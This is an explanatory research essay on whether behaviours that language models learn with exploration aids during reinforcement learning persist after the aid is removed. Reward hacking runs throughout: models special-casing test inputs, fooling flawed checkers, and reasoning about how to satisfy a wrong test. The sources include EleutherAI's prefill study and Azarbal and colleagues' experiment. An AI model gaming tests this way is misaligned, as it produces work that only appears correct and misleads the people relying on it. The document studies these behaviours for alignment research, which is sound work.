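# Do behaviors learned with exploration aids ("crutches") generalize like the aid or differently?

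## Why reinforcement learning misses rare behaviors, and the aids used to reach them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting it to do more of what scored well. Developers use it on large language models after the models have learned from text, often for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviors that the model already produces at least occasionally. If a behavior almost never appears, developers add an exploration aid, or crutch, during training to make the model produce it. The aid might be a hint or the opening words of an answer, and developers normally remove it before anyone uses the model. It is still unclear what the model has learned by then, which matters because an aid can bring out more than the intended behavior.

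Take a developer with a hard programming problem and a model that writes an honest solution to it once in 10,000 attempts. "Honest" means that the code does what the problem asks, instead of recognizing the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. The developer adds a line to the prompt, "pass the tests at any cost", and the rate of honest solutions climbs to one in four. Only honest solutions earn reward. After training, the developer deletes the line. (The numbers are made up, but the set-up is close to a real one.)

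### Why a group of failures gives no update

The model being trained is called the policy. In the basic cycle Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates answers to a set of prompts, a scorer grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In the example, a rollout is everything the model writes in response to the problem, both reasoning and code, and its reward is 1 for honest, working code and 0 for anything else.

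The usual rule for adjusting the weights is the policy gradient. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives every candidate token a probability, so we can compute the probability of any finished rollout. Calculus then gives the direction to adjust each weight to make that rollout more probable. The policy gradient multiplies this direction by a number rating how good the rollout was, then adds up the results for all the sampled rollouts. A rollout becomes more likely if its number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

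That number is the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, computes it by sampling several rollouts for the same problem and subtracting their average reward from each rollout's reward. If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, the average is 1/16, or 0.0625, so the success gets +0.9375 and each of the 15 failures gets −0.0625. Many versions also divide by the spread of rewards within the group, which rescales these numbers without changing their signs. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the advantages in a group always sum to zero.

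If all 16 attempts fail, the average score is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the algorithm multiplies every nudge by zero. The problem has used computing time without changing the weights. Sixteen successes also leave the weights unchanged, but in that case the model can already do the task. A different scoring rule wouldn't help much. If a developer gave each failure −1 and skipped the averaging, the update would make those 16 failures less likely. But the model could write countless other things, and *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a set of failures contains no information about which of those alternatives is correct.

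If each rollout succeeds with probability p, all 16 in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^16. At p = 1/10,000 that is 99.84%, so only about one group in 625 contains a success. With the extra line in the prompt, p is 25% and 99% of groups contain a success, so a problem that almost never changed the weights now nearly always does. Most of that gain comes well before p reaches 25%. *I-SDPO* (2026) puts the share of all-failure groups of 16 at 18.5% when the success rate is 10%, and at 2.8% when it is 20%.

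An aid can also be too strong. GRPO needs a group of rollouts with mixed results to produce an update. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, where G is the number of rollouts and p is the chance that each one succeeds. This probability is highest at p = 1/2. A hint that gives away the whole solution makes all 16 rollouts succeed, which again produces no update. The formula also shows that the problem with rare successes is too few rollouts. Averaged over infinitely many rollouts, a rare success would still move the weights in the right direction, but real training samples only a handful and nearly always misses it.

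Training runs do not sample anywhere near 625 groups of rollouts per problem. In the main runs of Liao and colleagues, each problem came up about four times, usually with eight rollouts each time. Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of their three models at mathematics, never produced a correct rollout for 40.2% of its training problems. For the strongest, Qwen3-4B, the figure was 1.3%, so the share of problems never solved depends heavily on how hard they are for the model. On harder problems, this share can be large even for a Qwen3-4B model. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave one 32 attempts at each problem in a set of competition-style mathematics, and it failed every attempt on more than half of them.

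Qu and colleagues tried to make a model's choices more random by adding a bonus for less predictable word choice. They tested this on problems that the model had failed 128 times out of 128. The bonus made hardly any more of them solvable, and the randomness grew until training could not recover. They also mixed in easier problems, in the hope that skills would carry over. Progress on the hard problems sped up at first, then leveled off below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone. The updates went to problems that the model could already solve. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) argues more generally that standard training mainly reweights outputs that are already likely under the policy.

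The same problem arises outside mathematics. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, wanted to study models that reward hack, meaning that they earn reward in ways the designers did not intend. According to its *Investigating reward hacking*, direct reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models did not produce this behavior.

### Five kinds of aid

The simplest aid is a hint in the prompt, such as "Pass the tests at any cost" or a plan for solving the problem. During training, Liao and colleagues have the model condense a reference solution into a plan, then attempt the problem with that plan in the prompt. They add the plan only after a group of unaided rollouts has failed, and make it more detailed if the failures continue. At test time the model gets only the problem. Qu and colleagues instead use the first steps of a written solution as the hint.

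With a prefill, the developer writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In the programming example, the model's reasoning might begin with "The tests are what count, so I will start with them." Unlike a hint, which comes from someone else, a prefill takes the place of the model's own words, and the rest of the answer has to follow from it. EleutherAI has used prefills to push a model toward exploits. It took the first part of a donor model's reasoning and placed it at the start of the subject model's reasoning. The donor was a fine-tuned version of the subject, so the borrowed text should still have resembled what the subject would write.

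Demonstrations are complete attempts by a person or a stronger model. A developer can train the model to copy them before reinforcement learning starts, or mix them in with the model's rollouts during it. LUFFY, a method that Liao and colleagues compare with their own, replaces one of the model's rollouts with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. If all 16 rollouts in a group failed, the substituted solution receives the +0.9375 calculated above, so the group produces an update again. But that update pushes the model toward text it would hardly ever have written. Imitation alone also cannot outperform the demonstrator, a limit listed in course slides from Stanford (2026). This is one reason to combine it with reinforcement learning.

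Guided decoding uses a second signal to bias decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into a choice of token. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the signal comes from a teacher model that is given an expert's solution. The student (the model in training) is not given the solution. At each step, the student can choose only tokens near the top of both models' lists, and it samples from these in proportion to its own probabilities. For example, if the student gives "sort" 60%, "count" 30% and "sum" 10%, but "sort" is not on the teacher's list, the student writes "count" 75% of the time and "sum" 25%. The method uses the teacher only after every rollout in a group has failed, and it rescued up to 80% of such groups.

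Activation steering changes a model's internal state without editing the text. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations, and adding a fixed list of numbers, a vector, to them shifts what the model tends to write. Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, subtract the activations of a failed rollout from those of a successful rollout on the same problem, and average similar differences into three vectors. During training they add one of the vectors to three quarters of the rollouts and leave the rest unsteered. The finished model runs without steering. The vectors have to come from problems that the model sometimes solves, because a problem with only failures gives no difference to compute. To steer toward a trait, such as a fixation on tests, a developer can contrast prompts instead. *Behavioral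 Couplings* (2026) computes the average activations under five system prompts that elicit a behavior and subtracts the average under five negative ones.

### What is left when the aid comes off

These aids differ in how far they take training away from the model's own behavior. Training is on-policy when the model learns from rollouts just produced by the same version of itself that the algorithm is updating, and off-policy when the rollouts come from another model, prompt or setting. A lecture from the Paris robotics institute ISIR, *From Policy Gradient to Actor-Critic methods*, distinguishes the "behavior policy" that generates the samples from the "target policy" that training is meant to improve.

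A solution written by DeepSeek-R1 is clearly off-policy. Hinted rollouts are harder to classify, because the model being trained wrote them, but with a hint in its prompt. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) counts them as off-policy, on the grounds that the model has to perform well without the hint. Liao and colleagues count theirs as on-policy, because they keep the hint in the prompt when they compute the update. These labels don't conflict, because they depend on which prompt the developer chooses to use for the update.

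The finished model faces a distribution shift, meaning that it is used under different conditions from those it was trained in. It practiced with the instruction "pass the tests at any cost" and now gets programming problems without it. One concern is about skill. Wang and colleagues note that guidance can start a model partway through a solution, at a point it could not have reached from the problem alone. The model may then learn to finish such solutions without learning how to start them.

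The rest of the worry is about dispositions, which are stable tendencies, including the kind of reasoning behind them, that show in many situations and not only in the trained one. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* distinguishes what a model does from why it does it. The "why" refers to internal features that carry over, at least partly, from one environment to another and "characterize the writer more than the situation," not to feelings. Rewards constrain these features weakly. For example, two rollouts can end in the same honest code, one because the model thought carefully about the problem, the other because it looked for ways to satisfy the tests and happened to find a real solution. Both get a reward of 1, and the update makes both kinds of reasoning more likely. The line in the prompt probably makes the second kind more common.

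So the developer deletes the line and hands the model a new problem, in which one of the tests is wrong. There are three views of what happens next:

- The model has taken over the disposition that the line elicited (internalization), and it bends its code to fit the faulty test although nobody has asked it to.
- The behavior has stayed tied to the line (conditional behavior), and the fixation on tests returns only when the prompt contains that line or something like it.
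- The reward has done the shaping, so honest code is what remains and the line that helped to produce it drops out.

Ariana Azarbal and a colleague tested something very close to this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), but used ordinary fine-tuning on selected answers instead of reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one incorrect test each, and a prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them. It wrote special cases 28% of the time. They threw those answers out, checked that only honest code was left, and trained the model on that. The model cheated less afterwards when the training examples kept the prompt and more when they left it out, even though the code was honest in both cases.

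## What is trained when the aid is kept, removed or swapped

Azarbal's two runs differed in the prompt placed before each answer during the update. Generating a rollout and training on it are separate steps, so a developer can use a different prompt for each.

Some notation makes the choices easier to compare. Call the task x, the aid c and the model's answer y. Then π(y|x, c) is the probability that the model gives answer y when it has both the task and the aid, and π(y|x) is the probability of the same answer to the task alone. In aided training, the rollouts come from π(y|x, c). The policy gradient then multiplies the advantage by ∇ log π, the direction that makes the answer more likely. The developer has to choose which probability π stands for:

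- With the aid kept, the update follows ∇ log π(y|x, c), and a good answer becomes more likely when the model sees the task together with the aid.
- With the aid removed, the update follows ∇ log π(y|x), and the answer becomes more likely for the task alone.
- With the aid swapped, the update follows ∇ log π(y|x, c′), where c′ is some other context, and the answer becomes more likely in that context.

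Suppose a developer tells a model to "pass the tests at any cost", the model writes an honest solution anyway, and the developer trains it on that solution. If the developer keeps the instruction in the training prompt, the model learns to write honest solutions when given that instruction. If the developer removes it, the model learns to write them when given only the problem. If the developer replaces it with "write general code", the model learns to write them after an instruction it hadn't seen when it wrote the original solution.

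If the aid is kept, the model trains in a situation that won't occur in use, which *Experience-Evolving Multi-Turn Tool-Use Agent with Hybrid Episodic-Procedural Memory* (2025) calls train–test mismatch. Removing the aid fixes this but trains the model on answers it would rarely have written without the aid, which the paper calls rollout–update mismatch. The paper considers this second mismatch much more harmful if uncontrolled, but it studies an agent that gets guidance only occasionally, so the same may not hold for a prompt that is present in every rollout. Swapping the aid for a different one can cause both mismatches. Some developers swap deliberately, as in recontextualization, which samples answers under one prompt and trains on them under a more permissive one.

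### Where the five aids fit

When the aid is a hint in the prompt, the training update can keep it, remove it or swap it. Liao and colleagues keep the hint. *Beacon* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images, removes it so that what the model finds with the hint carries over to the prompt without it.

A prefill is harder to place because it is part of the answer. If z is the prefilled opening and y is the rest, the log-probability of the whole answer splits in two:

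log π(z, y|x) = log π(z|x) + log π(y|x, z)

The first term covers writing the prefill, and the second covers continuing from it. Masking the prefill leaves the first term out of the update. Suppose the prefill is "The tests are what count, so I will start with them." With masking, the model learns to write honest code after that sentence, but without masking it also learns to write the sentence itself.

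*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts the model partway through a correct solution and masks this prefill, so the opening stays in context but training updates only on the words the model adds. This counts as keeping the aid. *ADHint* (2025) also trains on the opening words. This is closer to removing the aid, because it makes the whole answer more likely given the task alone. Since the model didn't generate the opening words, the method sets their sampling probability to 1.

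A demonstration is written by someone other than the model being trained, so there is no aid to keep. The update follows ∇ log π(y|x) over every token of the demonstrated answer y, given the prompt x.

In guided decoding, the aid restricts which tokens the sampler may choose. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how to keep such a restriction when computing the update. Its developers exclude very unlikely tokens during sampling, record which tokens were available at each step, and apply the same limits in the update. Their restriction comes from the model's own probabilities, but the same method would work for a teacher's list of allowed tokens.

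A steering vector can also stay on or come off during the weight update. Zeng and colleagues add it while the model writes and remove it for the update, so the unsteered model learns from the steered rollouts. Chen and colleagues' preventative steering keeps the vector on throughout training and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation prompting* describes it as a steering version of its own technique, which asks for an unwanted behavior during training so that the behavior appears less without the request. Zeng and colleagues want the model to learn the steered behavior, while preventative steering is meant to stop the model from learning it.

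### The importance weight

Once a developer has removed the aid, the rollouts come from the wrong distribution for the update. The standard correction multiplies each rollout's update by an importance weight:

w = π(y|x) / π(y|x, c)

An answer's weight is its probability without the aid divided by its probability with the aid. An answer that the model gives 50% of the time with the aid and 2% without it gets a weight of 0.04. Averaged over enough rollouts, the weighted updates equal those from unaided sampling.

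In practice there are never enough rollouts, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has 500 tokens and each is 5% less likely without the aid, the weight is 0.95^500, or about 7 in a trillion, so the rollout has practically no effect. But the average weight over all possible aided rollouts is exactly 1 (provided the aid doesn't make any answer impossible). If nearly all the weights are close to zero, a few rare ones must be enormous, and one of those can dominate a batch. Setlur and colleagues give this variance as a reason not to train on borrowed solutions with importance weights.

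A more basic difficulty is that an exact weight makes the expected update the same as in plain reinforcement learning, so the aid can change only how noisy the estimate is. If the unaided model almost never succeeds, that update is almost zero. Similarly, a theorem in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* gives a formula for how much hints speed up learning. The unaided success rate is one factor in the formula, so the benefit vanishes as that rate goes to zero.

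Developers therefore weaken the weight in several ways. Most of these methods compute a separate ratio for each token, given the text before it, instead of one product for the whole answer. This prevents the collapse to 7 in a trillion but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected, because the unaided model would seldom have produced the preceding text.

Zeng and colleagues also cap each token's ratio so that no token can dominate. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its own version of a cap limits the variance but introduces some bias, so the expected update is no longer the correct one. That paper deals with a milder mismatch, between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them, but the trade-off is the same.

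Clipping stops a ratio from having any further influence once it leaves a narrow band around 1. That makes sense when the sampling model and the updated model are nearly identical, but an aid pushes many ratios far below the band. In the experiments of *Adaptive Guidance*, clipping made training diverge after about 50 steps, and removing it made training stable. Training was also unstable when the ratios used the old model's probability without the hint as the denominator, because the rollouts had been sampled with the hint. The final method rescales the ratios so that tokens with unusually low ratios, which depend most on the hint, count for more.

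A developer can also drop the weight altogether and train the unaided model on the aided successes. The result is badly biased in the statistical sense, but the bias makes the method fast because it pulls the unaided model directly toward what the aided model wrote. That includes any habits of reasoning the aid introduced.

Guided decoding also has a problem that weighting can't solve. In the earlier example, the teacher ruled out "sort", which raised "count" from 30% to 75% and "sum" from 10% to 25%. Both get a weight of 0.4 (0.30/0.75 and 0.10/0.25), so the average weight is 0.4 instead of 1. The missing 0.6 is the student's own probability of "sort", which never appears in a rollout and so can't receive a weight. *Stale but Stable* (2026) lists two ways to avoid this: applying the same restriction during the update, as in DeepSeek-V3.2, or not restricting the sampling at all.

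### Reaching rare reward hacks with a prefill

EleutherAI's prefill study shows how poorly these weights can work. EleutherAI wanted to know how likely a model was to reward hack while the hacks were still too rare to observe. It built about 1,200 programming problems, each with a flawed checker that a particular trick could fool and a clue to the flaw. It then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of some tricks, saved copies along the way, and tested those copies on problems that called for other tricks. The study used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so it is evidence about prefills and weights, but not about what reinforcement learning does with them.

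Each prefill was the start of reasoning written by the donor model described earlier, which had been trained on hacks with the reasoning left out. EleutherAI counted the successful hacks, weighting each by the tested model's probability of writing that prefill divided by the donor's probability of writing it.

It also measured how natural each opening looked, using the probability the tested model assigned to it. At the first saved copy, five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8, or about one in 7 million. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −28.8 (about one in 3 trillion), and those from a fine-tuned Qwen model −44.5. Longer openings led to more hacking but looked less natural. With 100 words from the donor, the model hacked 18.6% of the time instead of 4.1%, but the log-probability fell to −145.9. Claude's openings produced hacks in less than 1%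 of attempts at every length.

The weighted estimates were far too low early in training. At the first copy, the estimated hack rate was 3 in a billion, while sampling many unaided answers gave about 3 in 10,000. At later copies, the estimates were within a factor of about four of the measured rates, and some were too high. One estimate was 1.4, which is impossible for a probability and shows how much a few large weights can distort an average.

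EleutherAI traced the early failure to the kind of hack that the prefill produced. It searched the reasoning behind the unaided hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". In an early copy of the model, the reasoning behind 35 of 56 hacks contained no such words, and ordinary reasoning had happened to end in code that fooled the checker. In a later copy, only 32 of 192 hacks lacked them. With the prefill, by contrast, the model was attempting a deliberate hack from its first words. The aided and unaided models therefore reached the same outcome through different reasoning, and a reward based only on the outcome would be the same for both.

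The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Using the first three copies tested, the trend separated every kind of hack that later became common from every kind that didn't. Using only the first two, it separated them well but not perfectly. This was an easy test, though, because most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on hacks.

### A toy model

A model with two parameters, a and b, can show how the three updates might lead to different outcomes. The probability of some behavior is σ(a + b·c), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and c is 1 with the aid and 0 without it. So a affects the behavior in every context, while b affects it only when the aid is present. With a = −4, the unaided probability is 1.8%. The behavior earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.

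The gradient of log σ with respect to a is 1 minus the behavior's probability. So the expected update to a is the behavior's probability during sampling times (1 minus its probability in the context used for the update).

| Setting | Chance during sampling | Expected update to a |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1.8% | 0.018 |
| Aid kept, b = 4 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Aid kept, b = 8 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| Aid removed after sampling, b = 4 | 50% | 0.49 |
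| Aid removed, with the exact importance weight, b = 4 | 50% | 0.018 |

Keeping a moderate aid in place makes learning about 14 times faster, but keeping a very strong one brings no gain. With b = 8, the aided model already shows the behavior nearly every time, so it has almost nothing left to learn, and its unaided chance of showing the behavior stays near 1.8%. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example from algebra. The hint "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a step that the model could have thought of, whereas a hint that writes out the factors does the step for it. Success with the factors written out is unlikely to carry over to unaided attempts.

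The table shows two of the three views. If the developer removes the aid at b = 4, the result is internalization, because all the learning goes into a and the model comes to produce the elicited behavior without the aid. If the developer keeps the aid at b = 8, the result is conditional behavior, which appears almost always with the aid and almost never without it.

To examine the view that the reward shapes what is learned, we need a second trait. Suppose the rewarded behavior is honest code and the second trait is a fixation on tests, with its own a and b. The instruction raises the fixation from 1.8% to 50%, but the reward ignores it. With the aid kept, the expected update to the fixation's a equals the covariance between fixation and reward. If fixated rollouts succeed exactly as often as the others, this covariance is zero. Honest code then gains 0.25 and the fixation gains nothing,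 so the instruction's only lasting effect is the gain in honest code. If fixated rollouts succeed more often, the fixation grows too.

When the aid is removed and no weight is applied, the fixation grows even if it has nothing to do with success. Half of the rewarded answers show the fixation, compared with 1.8% of the model's unaided answers. The update moves the model's rate part of the way toward the higher one, and the fixation's *a* rises by 0.24.

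The same arithmetic is consistent with the puzzling result of Azarbal's experiment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that filtering out the cheating answers lowers the share with the fixation from 50% to 30%. If the prompt is kept, the model gives the fixation a probability of 50%, but only 30% of the training answers have it, so the update to a is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. If the prompt is removed, the model's probability is 1.8%, so the update is about +0.28. The same answers therefore reduce the fixation when the prompt is kept and increase it when the prompt is removed, as happened with cheating in the experiment.

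### What the toy leaves out

The table uses raw rewards, while GRPO subtracts the group's average. Subtracting the average lowers the figure for a removed aid from 0.49 to 0.25, the same as for a kept one, and the unrewarded fixation stops growing as long as it is unrelated to success. So the problem with removed aids in the toy model applies most to methods that only copy successes, such as Azarbal's.

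The toy model also holds b fixed, although training with the aid in place would change b too. If b were trained, a and b would get identical updates whenever the aid is present. Raising the aided chance from 50% to 98% would then add 2 to each, which would bring the unaided chance to only 12%. In a real network the split may not be even, and much of the disagreement between the three views is about what determines the split.

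Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, measured something close to this split. They define k as the change that training causes in a trait without the training prompt, divided by the change with that prompt. A k of 1 means the whole change remains without the prompt, and a k of 0 means none of it does. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that had two qualities, such as being playful and brief, with an instruction that asked for only one of them. Over 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1, and a little lower where the effects were large. In the toy's terms, nearly all the learning went into a. However, the instructions were short and concerned style, and the model was trained to imitate fixed answers.

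*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found the opposite tendency. Training with even a fixed, arbitrary prompt could keep learned traits from showing up when the prompt was absent. The learning went partly into b, although the prompt's meaning had nothing to do with the traits.

The toy model also doesn't explain why there should be an a at all. A model that, like a lookup table, stored a separate chance for every context would learn nothing about the unaided task from aided practice. Setlur and colleagues make this point about back-generalization, their finding that training only on problems with a prefilled opening improves the model on problems without one. The improvement has to come from parameters that both kinds of problem share. A single number also can't represent the reasoning in a long answer, so the toy model can't show whether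 "fixation on tests" is one trait or several that happen to occur together.

### Four tests for what the model learned

The table shows what each view predicts for a model trained with the instruction "pass the tests at any cost" but rewarded only for honest code. These testable predictions make the three outcomes easier to tell apart.

| Test | Internalization | Conditional behavior | The reward does the shaping |
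|---|---|---|---|
| The same task, unaided | Honest code more often, along with the fixation on tests | Little change from before training | Honest code more often, without the fixation |
| New tasks, unaided | The fixation appears there too, for example when a test is wrong | Little change | Honest code, as far as the skill carries over |
| Contexts that resemble the aid | About the same as without the aid | The aided behavior returns | About the same as without the aid |
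| Traits nobody trained | Traits related to the fixation also change | They change only near the aid | They change only if they went along with reward |

The easiest evaluation is the same task without the aid, and it is often the main one in research on reasoning. Improvement on it is evidence against purely conditional behavior but doesn't distinguish between the other two views, because both predict more honest code. A model that has memorized solutions would also pass. New tasks control for memorization. They can also reveal a fixation on tests if some reward honesty and others reward cheating, as a problem with a faulty test does.

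A behavior tied to one prompt may also appear under similar prompts, so contexts that resemble the aid need a separate check. In the toy, a context halfway between no aid and the full aid has c = 0.5. With b = 8, the chance of the behavior there is σ(−4 + 4), or 50%, even though the model looks almost unchanged without the aid. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) suggests that models trained with inoculation prompts might learn to express the unwanted trait only when something in the context triggers it. One practical check is to run the finished model under several prompts, as *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* does with prompts that encourage misbehavior, discourage it or don't mention it.

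The last test is for changes in traits that the training didn't target. Wichers and colleagues rated their models on eight traits, including confidence, optimism and skepticism, although each training set targeted only two. In the programming example, a tester might check whether the model has started to flatter users or tailor essays to the grading rubric. The tester also has to read the model's reasoning, not just the final code, because EleutherAI's early and late hacks could pass the same checker but differed in how the model arrived at them.

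Different traits can generalize differently within one model. In the toy model with the aid kept at b = 4, honest code spreads to the unaided model while the fixation stays where it was, so a result for the rewarded skill doesn't show what happened to the disposition that came with it.

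## The view that the model takes over the disposition the aid elicited

If the internalization view is right, deleting "pass the tests at any cost" after training comes too late, because the way of thinking that the line brought out is already in the weights. The argument has three premises:

1. The aid changes how the model reasons as well as what it answers. With the line in the prompt, more of the rollouts dwell on the tests.
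2. Training strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded answer, including any that the answer didn't need.
3. Those computations can run without the aid, so the model goes on using them when the aid is gone.

Anyone can check the first premise by reading rollouts. The other two are about what happens inside the network and are harder to test.

### Reward as a reinforcer of computations

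Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued for the second premise in 2022 while objecting to the idea that a system trained on reward will end up wanting reward. In policy gradient methods, reward is only a number that scales the weight update, so it reinforces the computations that led to it. In Turner's example, someone goes for pizza with friends and enjoys it, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led the person there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". A thought like "this will be so rewarding" grows stronger only if the person had it on the way.

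On this account, what a model learns depends on which thoughts occur during a rollout, and an aid changes which thoughts occur. GRPO does train on these thoughts, since it normally gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If one rollout in 16 succeeds, the sentence "I need to make sure the tests pass" gets the same +0.9375 as the code that solved the problem, whether or not the sentence helped. As in the toy model, if the sentence has no bearing on success, failed rollouts cancel this reinforcement on average, but they can't do so when a method trains only on successes.

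Turner supports the third premise with a conjecture that training changes a network most easily along concepts it already has. Someone who already runs from wolves and then gets a fright from a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. Similarly, a model that already has a general concept of satisfying tests might come to use it more on all prompts, because that is an easier change than building a special version for prompts that contain one particular line. A few months later, Turner revised the argument to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The new wording leaves room for the conditional view, since "prompts that contain this line" could be one of those kinds of situations.

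### Context distillation

Developers already rely on something like the third premise when they use context distillation. They sample a model's answers with an instruction in the prompt, then remove this aid and train the model to give the same answers without it.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) dates context distillation to 2021 and 2022. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) notes that different researchers had independently discovered versions of it. That paper treats the method as a general way for a model to learn, while related work focused more on avoiding the computation needed to process a long prompt every time.

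In the version of Ye and colleagues, the student writes its answers without the context, and a teacher that has the context grades every token. The teacher can be a frozen copy of the same model. At each position t, the update reduces the divergence

D = Σ π(v|x, y₍<t₎) · log [ π(v|x, y₍<t₎) / π_teacher(v|c, x, y₍<t₎) ]

where y₍<t₎ is the answer so far and the sum runs over the possible next tokens v. D is zero when the student without the context gives every token the same probability as the teacher with it. Because the student writes the text, this is on-policy training, and the student gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

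One test of on-policy context distillation used Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without stepping into a hole. The context was a list of lessons the model had drawn from earlier games. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 6.3% of the time without the lessons and 31.4% with them in the prompt. After on-policy context distillation, it succeeded 38.3% of the time without them, compared with 35.2% for the older method. Both distilled models therefore did slightly better without the lessons in the prompt than the original model did with them.

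The technique has since spread to image generation. In *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026), the teacher gets the user's request and an improved prompt from an agent, while the student gets only the request. The paper argues that training the student with the improved prompt would leave the agent's knowledge in the input.

These results show that a model can keep an instruction's benefits after the instruction is removed, but not that it has absorbed the instruction completely. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Returns* by restoring the context after distillation in 14 combinations of models and tasks. A model that had absorbed the context should have done about equally well with and without it. Accuracy fell in 8 of the 14, and with the context restored, models often got questions wrong that they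 had gotten right without it. The likely cause is that distillation trains the model only without the context and doesn't constrain its behavior with it. Penalizing differences between the model's behavior with and without the context reduced this damage in 12 of the 14 cases. The drop counts against a simple version of internalization, in which the aid becomes redundant, but it doesn't support the conditional view either, which predicts that restoring the aid would help.

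### Honest answers that increased hacking

In ordinary context distillation, the training answers show the behavior the model was instructed to produce, so it is unsurprising that the model learns it. In their August 2025 experiment with faulty tests, Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner removed the answers that showed hacking, to test whether a model can learn a tendency to hack from answers in which it never hacks.

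The programming problems were simple, and the prompt included the tests. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to pass them and warned that it would get no reward otherwise, which led it to hack 28% of the time.

For each problem, the researchers sampled ten answers and picked one at random from those a language model had judged honest. They then filtered the set again and read through it by hand, and found two or three special-cased solutions the judge had missed. This left 146 answers, each with reasoning followed by code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers, once with the instruction and once without, and tested the resulting models on new problems of the same kind.

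As described earlier, hacking fell when the training examples kept the instruction and rose when they left it out. The model trained without the instruction hacked nearly as often as one trained entirely on hacks with the instruction in place. The second model was learning to cheat when told to, which needn't make it cheat unprompted, so the comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. Training on hacks without the instruction produced the most hacking.

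The reasoning in the honest answers offers an explanation. In it, the model mentioned the tests in half of the answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the largest of three numbers, and a test expected 10 when the largest was 30. The model planned in its reasoning to return the first number in some cases to satisfy the test, but its code returned the true maximum. The filter checked only the code, so it let this answer through. Most of the data was less suspicious. In a random sample of ten answers, the researchers judged seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

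They also trained other OpenAI models on the same answers from GPT-4o-mini. Training without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which had hacked a lot before training. In every model, it still led to more hacking than training with the instruction.

The two declines are compatible with internalization, because one process could cause both the rises and the declines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's reasoning is directed at passing the tests 5% of the time and that half of those cases end in a hack, which gives a hack rate of 2.5%. Training on the honest answers moves the share of test-directed reasoning toward the 32% found in the data and teaches the model to finish such reasoning with honest code. If the share reaches 32% and the chance of a hack after such reasoning falls from 50% to 30%, the new hack rate is 0.32 × 0.30,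 or 9.6%, nearly four times the old one. A model that starts with test-directed reasoning 80% of the time, and the same 50% chance of a hack, has a hack rate of 40%, which the same training lowers to 9.6%.

So the model moves toward the mixture of reasoning in its training data, and whether it hacks more as a result depends on where it starts. The calculation also suggests the rise might be temporary. With more training on honest answers, the 30% should keep falling while the share of test-directed reasoning levels off at 32%.

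The declines weaken one piece of evidence, the gap between the two kinds of training in GPT-4.1. That gap could come entirely from the version with the instruction, which teaches the model to stay honest even when told to cheat. The rises in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are better evidence, because those models hacked more than they had before any training. The direction of the prompt change also matters, since sampling under a prompt that discourages hacking and training under a more permissive one reduces hacking.

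### Subliminal learning as a second channel

Something besides the readable reasoning may also have carried the tendency over. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, researchers give a teacher model the system prompt "You love cats" and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest without that prompt. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats much more often than before. This is context distillation with every visible trace of the instruction removed, and Azarbal's honest code might have carried a preference for hacking in the same way.

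Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the mechanism by measuring how the "You love cats" prompt shifts the teacher's activations on average, which gives a steering vector. Fine-tuning on the numbers shifted the student's activations in much the same direction, although the student never had the prompt. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the preference. Traits that a steering vector couldn't bring out, such as a preference for raccoons, generally didn't transfer.

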